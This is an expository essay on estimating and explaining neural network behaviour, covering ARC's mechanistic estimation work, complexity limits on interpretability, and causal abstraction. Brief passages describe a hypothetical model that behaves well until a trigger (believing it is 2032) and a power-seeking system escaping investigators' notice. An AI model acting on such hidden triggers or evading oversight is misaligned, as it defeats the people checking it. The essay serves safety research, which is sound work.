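Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, shows what a useful summary can look like. Each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the next cell is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. Two cars generally indicate a jam, one indicates free-flowing traffic and none indicates empty road. These three states follow an exact rule of their own, so an observer can predict the movement of jams without tracking individual cars.

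These results undermine the argument that a trained network's choices must be unpredictable if its computation is irreducible. Even if a network were proved irreducible, a summary of its behavior, such as which of two actions it will take, might still be easy to predict. But the results don't guarantee that such a summary exists for what an observer wants to know, and the Rule 110 example shows how uninformative an available summary can be. Finding a summary would also be far harder for a large network than for an elementary automaton. The automaton applies the same eight-entry rule to every cell, while the network has billions of different weights and its activations are not limited to two values.

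The exactness condition is also stricter than most observers of a network need. They might accept a summary that is right 99% of the time on the network's usual inputs. Such summaries should be easier to find, but observers would have less reason to trust them on unusual inputs. Rule 128, by contrast, would describe the large black regions of Rule 146 perfectly even on unusual inputs.

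## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the network

The standard way to estimate how often a network does something, such as giving dangerous instructions, is to run it on many random inputs and count. After N independent runs, the typical error in an estimated frequency p is √(p(1 − p)/N). So 10,000 runs measure a frequency near 50% to within about half a percentage point, whatever the size of the network. Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. If something happens on one input in a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 runs will never produce it.

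A mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour comes from reasoning about its weights instead of from sampled runs. We can compare it fairly with a sampling-based estimate by giving both the same amount of computing and seeing which has the smaller error.

### The matching sampling principle

Mechanistic estimates should never have to lose this comparison, according to a conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. The center (ARC), which does mathematical research on AI safety, calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network design M has an estimator G that does at least as well as sampling if it receives a short explanation π of the particular weights θ. G also receives a context c and a tolerance ε, and it estimates the network's average output in that context over random inputs x. It has to meet three conditions:

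- It takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, the budget is 10,000 runs and the permitted squared error is 1/10,000 of the variance.

Without the context, the explanation could contain the right answer and G could copy it. A context of 100 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰ values, and an explanation about as long as the weights is too short to hold a separate answer for each.

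ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses the word to mean that G deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but G checks 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator shouldn't extend that pattern to the other inputs without a structural reason, so it should still count them as 0 on average and answer 100/2ⁿ for inputs of n bits. ARC defends this seemingly perverse answer by arguing that if the network really does always output 1, a short explanation of that fact exists, and G will give the right answer once it has that explanation.

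Deduction could match sampling by using a circuit's structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, but a crude analysis predicts 0.5. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten bits matter, G can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average with about a tenth of the work. With time for only 512 checks, however, G would do just slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that G can match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from the principle.

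The explanation is input for an algorithm. It may be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people, so a successful estimator could predict how often an agent does something without helping anyone understand why.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation alongside it, using about as much computation as training does. G has to use this explanation without verifying it, since there may be no quick way to check it.

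### A probability too small to sample

ARC illustrates the possible gains with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that all three hold. Finding a single case by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while ARC estimates that measuring the conditions separately would take about three million.

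Three million runs is optimistic, because each condition would occur only about once in a million runs. Measuring each to within 10% would take about 100 million runs, and sampling the combination would still take billions of times more. The main difficulty is establishing that the conditions are independent. If one rare trigger sets off all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

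In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news from 2032, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies. Someone who could read its internals might instead find, say, three neurons that respond to different details of the news and switch the behaviour when all three fire. Without knowing which input makes each neuron fire, they could randomise the details they can't guess, such as the president's name, and estimate the probability that all three fire on a random input of this kind. Even a tiny probability would be a warning, because the trigger could become common in 2032.

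A listener at Hilton's talk objected that finding a distribution that includes the trigger seems hard in itself. It is easier than finding one convincing input, but testers still need some idea of what kind of situation to randomise.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

The best-developed mechanistic estimates are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by a table of weights, W, and then applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output for inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, without running any inputs through the network.

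One version of their method keeps track of the mean μ of every unit and a table Σ of the variances and covariances, which record how much units vary and how far they vary together. At each layer it does the following:

1. It replaces μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ, which is how means and covariances change when we multiply by W.
2. It treats each unit's total as normally distributed and uses a formula to find the mean and variance after ReLU.
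3. It multiplies the covariance of each pair of units by the probability that the first is positive and the probability that the second is positive.

After the last layer, μ is the estimate.

For example, two units might compute x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ from the inputs x₁ and x₂. Before ReLU, both values have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Each unit is positive half the time, so the method estimates their covariance as 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. The exact covariance is 0.18. If a unit in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU, the method gives the difference a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38 and so estimates a mean output of 0.25. The exact mean is 0.18, so the estimate is almost 40% too high.

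Part of the error comes from the third step, which keeps only the first term of an infinite series. The rest arises because the difference isn't normally distributed. It is exactly zero about a third of the time, when both units are off. Both errors shrink in a wide network with random weights. With n units per layer, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, which makes the later terms of the series tiny. Each total also sums many weakly related numbers, so its distribution is close to normal.

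Greater accuracy requires more detailed statistics, called cumulants. Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. A unit's covariance with itself (its variance) doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues calculate such terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

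### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width n, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it applies only when the required squared error is at most of order 1/n². It also ignores constant factors, so the algorithm won't necessarily be 256 times faster on a network of width 256.

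They therefore tested ReLU networks of that width, using about 17 billion sampled runs per network to establish the right answer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four layers, the gain was usually between 10 and 100, and in some cases the algorithm matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants of order four. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth.

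These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the algorithms often run slower than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it output 1 if a unit's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs would take. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, or about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every rival method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

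This threshold unit is the closest the experiments come to a decision, since we could read it as an agent that acts when some total is high enough. But the method estimates only how often the agent acts across all inputs. To find out what it does on a given input, we could run the network once, which takes less computation. The inputs were also random noise from a known distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of requests that people send to a chatbot.

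### Trained networks

Random weights are the most serious restriction, because an untrained network does nothing useful. ARC explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low-order ones will miss them. It proposes giving the estimator advice about which cumulants to track and updating this advice at every training step. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. The estimator receives a set of tables as advice and must sum an infinite series built from them. ARC could compute this sum by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

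In earlier experiments, Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested competing methods on trained language models, using small transformers (the type of network behind most chatbots) with one to four layers. They chose a word such as "tree" and estimated how often the model would rank it as the most likely next word on random text. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

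Their best method based on internals split each final activation vector into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 100,000 runs into ten billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and it isn't purely mechanistic because it starts from sampled runs. It did clearly better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this. Importance sampling might fail on a trigger like the 2032 one because it has to find inputs that set off the trigger.

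Paul Christiano, ARC's director, argues for continuing this research in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Anyone can run a model such as GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves some type of mathematics problem, but nobody can work out the rate from its weights. Christiano thinks an explanation very probably exists, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they have found in a computation. However, he thinks finding it is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%.

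In the comments on the post, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. His example was AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One commenter reported calculating the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights and matching the sampled figure, 0.953019, exactly. The code was private, and the exact match is suspicious because a sampled figure has some random error, so an independent calculation should differ from it slightly.

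Another commenter objected that no analysis of a network can determine whether its behaviour is aligned with what people want, because this also depends on the people and the circumstances. ARC's method does need someone else to define the event whose probability it estimates. Christiano explained that it would give a chess program a lower probability of winning in games where the program isn't trying to win, but would never report that the program isn't trying. To watch for an attempt to seize power, one could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong. He acknowledged that this fails if the system can act in a way investigators wouldn't notice.

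### Which questions are hard

Complexity theory offers a different kind of evidence, about what no algorithm can do quickly for every network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers systems that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. For example, a car might use inputs such as "the light is red" and "the crossing is clear" to decide whether to go. The paper compares three types of system: decision diagrams (which generalise decision trees), single-layer networks, and MLPs with hidden layers.

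| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Single-layer networks | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
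| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A question is in NP if a yes answer has evidence that we can check quickly. For the first question, the evidence is a list of inputs to change, and we can check it by running the network again. A question is in coNP if a no answer has such evidence. The complete problems are the hardest in their class, and no algorithm solves every instance of one in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Most expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder still. The class #P consists of the counting versions of NP problems.

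MLPs are hard to analyse because they can represent any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". A method that could quickly tell whether any input makes a given MLP output 1, and that worked for every MLP, could therefore also quickly tell whether any given formula can be true. Networks trained for practical purposes may be much easier to analyse, since nobody designed them to encode difficult formulas.

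The last row shows that counting exactly how many inputs give a yes is #P-complete even for a single-layer network, but 10,000 sampled runs will estimate the proportion to within about half a percentage point. The hardness results therefore don't rule out the matching sampling principle, which requires no more accuracy than sampling provides. They do limit what it can achieve for very rare events. Unless P = NP, no fast method that works from the weights alone can always tell whether an MLP with n inputs gives a yes on one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs or on none. ARC has to hope that trained networks have explainable structure that the worst cases lack.

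### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time methods. To say how slow the best algorithms must be, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2ᶜⁿ. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-part clauses can be true. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

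The practical effect is small. The new algorithms take time 2 to the power of roughly n log log n/√(log n), and this exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Interviewed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences, and Paturi said the research built on the hypothesis would not simply disappear.

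Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that much of it survives with a small change. They replaced the refuted hypothesis with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they proved equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this claim. A lower bound that used to exclude every exponent growing more slowly than n now excludes n^0.99, but not n/log n.

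The four MLP queries are proven to be complete problems, and concluding that they are hard requires only P ≠ NP or similar standard assumptions, not the refuted hypothesis. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can answer the first question for every MLP with n inputs in time 2^(n^0.99), even with extra time polynomial in the size of the network, because an MLP can encode a 3-SAT formula with one input per variable. Trying every input takes about 2ⁿ runs.

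Barceló and colleagues also proved that some queries are harder for deep MLPs than for shallow ones, using parameterised complexity, the study of whether a problem becomes manageable when one quantity, k, stays small. The theory's central assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is that no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a network of n points in time F(k) × nᶜ, where c is a constant and F is any computable function. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so the hypothesis's refutation removed one reason to believe it. But nobody has shown that the assumption is false, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses it to recover many bounds that had depended on the refuted hypothesis.

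### Circuits with guarantees

Many interpretability researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. They usually test a candidate by fixing the activations in the rest of the network and comparing outputs on sample inputs, which doesn't show whether the outputs would match on other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the circuit and the full network agree to within a chosen tolerance on every input in a continuous region, such as all slight variations of a photograph. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeds both the same input and uses a verification program to determine whether their outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. A second type of guarantee covers every value that the activations outside the circuit could take on inputs from such a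 region.

In experiments on vision networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after even tiny changes to the input, while the new method produced circuits proven to match it throughout a chosen region of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that region, so it can't rule out a trigger there.

The amount of computation needed to find a circuit depends on how small the circuit must be. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proposed a weak requirement that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal would break the agreement. A binary search can find such a circuit with a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the number of components, or about 10 for 1,000 components. Making sure that every remaining component is necessary can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of components, or around a million for 1,000 components.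 Each check may itself be slow, because it must determine whether any input in a region produces a certain result, much like the hard queries for MLPs.

Even then, the circuit may not be the smallest or the only one. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, that combines six components with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output always equals x₂. One component copies x₂ and is a faithful circuit by itself. Another faithful circuit combines a component that copies x₁ with one that computes x₁ XOR x₂, and it needs both. Both circuits predict the output correctly on every input, but they imply different explanations of how the network computes it.

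## How a description in terms of decisions relates to a description of mechanism

More than one explanation may fit an agent's choices, just as two circuits fitted the XOR network. We therefore need a way to tell whether an explanation in terms of the agent's values correctly describes the mechanism. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly about brains, but their arguments are easier to check in a much smaller agent.

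Suppose an agent chooses between two feeders. It has four units, which register the food on the left (u₁), the danger on the left (u₂), the food on the right (u₃) and the danger on the right (u₄). It computes

output = u₁ − u₂ − u₃ + u₄

and goes left if the output is positive and right otherwise. In situation A the units hold 5, 1, 4 and 2, so the output is 2 and the agent goes left. In situation B they hold 3, 2, 9 and 3, so the output is −5 and it goes right.

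That is the agent's entire low-level computation. At the decision level, we can say the agent values each feeder at its food minus its danger and picks the one with the higher value. In situation A it values left at 4 and right at 2, and in situation B it values left at 1 and right at 6.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that explaining an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why that suits its task. For the feeder agent, that is working out which side offers more food net of danger. The algorithmic level covers the system's representations and steps, such as subtracting danger from food on each side and comparing the results. The implementation level covers the physical parts, here the four units and their wiring.

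Many algorithms can perform the same computation. If each unit takes whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible situations, and an agent that looked up the right answer for each one in a table would make the same choices as one that subtracts. Someone who knows only the computational level can predict both agents' choices, as long as the agents do their job well.

Predicting an agent's mistakes usually requires the lower levels of description. Suppose unit 3, which registers the food on the right, can't go above 5. If the left has food 5 and danger 1, and the right has food 9 and danger 3, then food minus danger is 4 on the left and 6 on the right. From a description of the task, we would expect the agent to go right. But the unit registers the 9 as a 5, so the agent values the right at only 2 and goes left.

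Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski objected that researchers can't study the levels separately, because facts about neurons (such as how slow they are) rule out many algorithms. They also pointed out that the brain has many more than three levels of organisation. Marr's defenders can accept both points, since he claimed that each level needs its own explanation, which still allows evidence from one level to bear on another. Trained networks raise a harder problem. The designer of a cash register knows that it is supposed to add, but nobody chose the algorithm that a trained network uses, so researchers have to infer it. Marr's scheme doesn't include a test of whether they have inferred it correctly.

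### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a system's behaviour. We can use the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the system works as designed (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). When we take the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well and extensively in this way is an agent with beliefs and desires.

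In the 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett answered the objection that this makes beliefs and desires a convenient fiction. He argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every item, even if the short description gets a few items wrong. "It goes where food minus danger is greater" replaces a list of 10,000 choices, so the pattern in the feeder agent's behaviour is real in this sense.

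But the pattern is just as real for the agent that uses a table, even though that agent never weighs food against danger. Ned Block raised this kind of objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous list, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Dennett replied that the list would be impossibly large, so anything that converses well must have a more compact organisation. This is a good reply about conversation, but it doesn't identify that organisation, and a small agent could use a table.

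List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats successful prediction as evidence of agency instead of as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On this view, we could predict every choice made by the agent with the table and still be wrong to call it an agent.

The evidence may also fit more than one set of beliefs and goals. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Similarly, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that different attributions of belief might yield identical predictions in every situation we care about. Inferring rewards from choices has the same problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding that the measures of goal-directedness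 it examines can't be said to track goals at all.

### Davidson's case against strict laws

Donald Davidson argued that mental descriptions would never line up exactly with physical ones. In the 1970 essay *Mental Events*, Davidson defended three claims that seem to conflict:

- Mental events cause physical events, as when a decision causes an arm to rise.
- Whenever one event causes another, some strict law (a law without exceptions) covers them.
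- No strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones.

Davidson's solution was that every mental event is also a physical event. When a decision causes a movement, a strict law covers them, but the law applies to the decision as physically described.

The third claim rests on how we attribute beliefs and desires. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or may expect sun and want shade. We decide between these by looking at everything else the person says and does, and preferring the interpretation that makes them reasonably rational overall. Physics has no such standard of rationality, so Davidson thought that any match between mental and physical terms must have exceptions.

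Jaegwon Kim and others objected that this leaves mental properties with no causal role. If the decision moves the arm only because of its physical properties, its being a decision seems to make no difference. Davidson replied that events cause one another however we describe them, and that mental properties can matter because events can't differ mentally without differing physically. This reply is not fully convincing, because a shadow also can't change unless the object or the light does, yet it doesn't move anything.

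Even if Davidson was right, his claim does little to limit prediction, because it excludes only laws without exceptions. A probe could still predict a decision correctly 95% of the time. The feeder agent has an exact link between the two levels, since the value of left always equals u₁ − u₂. But this value is much simpler than a human desire. We can attribute it without asking what else the agent believes or wants, so Davidson's reasoning doesn't apply to it.

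### List's open alternatives

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) argues that a person can have more than one option even if physics allows only one future. Each physical state corresponds to one state in a psychological description, and many physical states can share that psychological state because the description leaves out most physical detail. Determinism means that two physical histories that match up to some time also match afterwards. Two psychological histories can still match up to that time and then diverge, because different physical histories may underlie them.

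For example, we might describe the feeder agent only as having seen both feeders and being about to choose. This description fits situation A, where the agent is certain to go left, and situation B, where the agent is certain to go right. The computation is deterministic, but the description is compatible with either choice. In List's terms, both choices are agentially possible.

List's argument in *Agential possibilities* (2023) depends on which descriptions our best theories of agents use, so it does not extend to a spinning coin. The coin seems to pass the same test, since "spinning" is compatible with both heads and tails, but no good theory treats a coin as choosing. Economists and psychologists explain behaviour by treating people as choosing from a set of options, and List argues that we cannot explain human behaviour without viewing people as agents who have options. If our best theories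 need the options, List thinks we should accept them as real, as we do with magnetic fields.

Birch (2020) makes the strongest objection, a formal one, in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*. He points out that List's definition of agential possibility assumes its conclusion by holding only the psychological past fixed. Birch considers pairs of a physical history and a psychological history, and adds a bridging principle that a pair is possible for the agent only if its physical history is still physically possible. In a deterministic world, the initial state and the laws fix the physical history, and σ, the mapping from physical to psychological histories, fixes the psychological one. If the agent can't change the initial state, the laws or σ, only one action is possible. Gebharter (2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a probabilistic model in *Free will as a higher-level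 phenomenon*.

Birch acknowledges that List could reject the bridging principle on the grounds that it changes what "can" means when we talk about agents. The disagreement is then about which facts to hold fixed when we say that an agent can do something. Observers don't need to settle this to predict the agent, because anyone who can read the four units knows whether it is in situation A or B, and so knows what it will do. List doesn't dispute this and denies that free will requires unpredictability.

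List accepts that a deterministic theory of psychology would undermine the argument, and the feeder agent seems to be such a case. Once the description includes the agent's two values, it allows only one choice. If the agent used a softmax rule with the same values, both choices would remain possible at the decision level, even if the random numbers came from a deterministic program.

### Causal abstraction

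Unlike these positions, causal abstraction includes a procedure for checking a particular decision-level description against a particular network. It treats both the description and the network as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for instance by setting a variable to a chosen value, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

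Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. We need a map τ from states of L to states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. The two models agree if

τ(result of running L under intervention i) = result of running H under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. This means that we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. The coarse-grainings of cellular automata met a similar condition, but only for undisturbed runs.

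*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls this general condition arguably too flexible. We also can't tell from agreement alone where in the network each high-level variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) worked through several definitions and ended with constructive abstraction, which they consider the cleanest. Under this definition, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and we compute its value from that group alone. Groups can't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none.

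### Swapping values in the feeder agent

Researchers usually test a proposed match with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

For the feeder agent, the proposal is that units 1 and 2 carry the value of left and units 3 and 4 carry the value of right. We run the agent in situation A and swap in activations from situation B:

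| Units taken from B | Activations | Output | Agent goes | Values of left and right | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 2 | Left | 4 and 2 | Left |
| 3 and 4 | 5, 1, 9, 3 | −2 | Right | 4 and 6 | Right |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 4, 2 | −1 | Right | 1 and 2 | Right |
| All four | 3, 2, 9, 3 | −5 | Right | 1 and 6 | Right |

The predictions are correct every time. They would be correct for any other pair of situations too, because the output always equals the value of left minus the value of right.

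A wrong proposal can fail this test. Suppose a researcher thinks that units 2 and 4 carry the value of right. Swapping them should then raise that value from 2 to 6 and send the agent right. Instead, the activations become 5, 2, 4 and 3, the output is still 2, and the agent goes left. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. It is 100% for the correct proposal and lower for this one.

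The test can also identify by-products. Suppose a fifth unit holds a copy of u₃ − u₄ but sends no output to other units. A probe could read the value of right from it perfectly, but swapping its activation would never change the choice, which shows that the agent doesn't use it.

Swapping activations has an advantage over steering or setting units to zero, because each swapped group comes from a real run. But the combination may still be unnatural. For example, the second row of the table pairs the left feeder from one situation with the right feeder from another, and the two might never occur together in the agent's environment.

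Networks rarely keep each variable in a separate unit. Suppose the feeder agent passes its values through two further units, p and q, where p is the sum of the two values and q is left minus right. In situation A, p = 6 and q = 2. In situation B, p = 7 and q = −5. Replacing either unit's value in A with its value from B changes both left and right. To keep A's left value but use B's right value, we convert A's p and q back into left = 4 and right = 2, replace the 2 with B's 6, and convert again. This gives p = 10 and q = −2, and since q is negative, the agent goes right, as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this operation a distributed interchange intervention.

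Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a physical system carries out a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after a suitable translation of this kind. One of their examples is a network trained to report, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find this algorithm's variables in groups of individual units, but found them after rotating a layer's activations, which mixes the units in fixed proportions without losing information.

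### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a simple translation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows translations of any complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on complexity and under certain assumptions, if a network solves a task, every algorithm that solves the same task is an abstraction of it. The test then can't distinguish between those algorithms. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce identical activations in any layer, that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. The possible inputs must also be countable, as texts and digital images are.

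This works roughly because, if every input leaves distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can convert the result into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network mainly supplies a different label for each input. Krumm and Müller's counting machine has the same problem.

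For instance, an absurd algorithm for the feeder agent might first record whether the amount of food on the left is odd. It then picks the better feeder if the record is right and the worse one if it is wrong. In an undisturbed run the record is never wrong, so this algorithm always makes the same choices as the agent. In a network that met the assumptions, a complicated enough map would appear to find the record and would pass every swap test.

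Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

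Given this result, researchers who allow any map can find whatever they look for, but if they allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if we allow only very simple maps, more than one explanation can fit. In a second decision-level description of the feeder agent, the agent adds up the case for going left (food on the left plus danger on the right, or u₁ + u₄) and the case for going right (danger on the left plus food on the right, or u₂ + u₃). In situation A these come to 7 and 5, so the agent goes left. If we replace the activations of units 2 and 3 with those from situation B, the case for right rises to 11, so this description predicts that the agent will go right. The activations are now 5, 2, 9 and 2, the output is −4, and the agent does go right.

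This description passes every swap test, as the original does, but only the original gives the agent a value for each feeder. More detail about the network could give us a reason to prefer one of them. If the agent had a middle layer with one unit for u₁ − u₂ and another for u₃ − u₄, only the original description would have variables for those units and so explain what happens when we change them. But in this agent all four units feed directly into the output, so we have no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

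Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They found many circuits that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly on its own, and several consistent ways to interpret the units in each circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they tested only two, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

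Their candidates were logic circuits in a tiny network, so this doesn't show how many explanations a large model would allow. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It examined GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed only in their random starting point, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. The models each have 144 attention heads (components that move information between words). By the paper's criterion, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient in each of the five models, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. A precise enough question about one network can therefore have a unique answer, at least for circuits of a given size.

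The same comparison shows that an explanation of one network may not hold for another that behaves similarly. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. The paper also reports on 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient circuit had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

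Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. This standard is reasonable for forecasting the feeder agent's choices, since both descriptions give identical forecasts. It is less satisfactory for someone who plans to modify the agent and wants to know whether it has a "value of left" to modify.

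### Testing the repairs

The simplest remedy for the dilemma is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. For the largest Pythia model, a linear map matched almost perfectly only once training was complete, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own performance. An eight-layer non-linear map matched almost perfectly throughout, even before training began. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

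*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. On tasks that needed more flexible maps, pure rotations failed to find meaningful representations, while adding other linear operations increased the risk of finding spurious ones.

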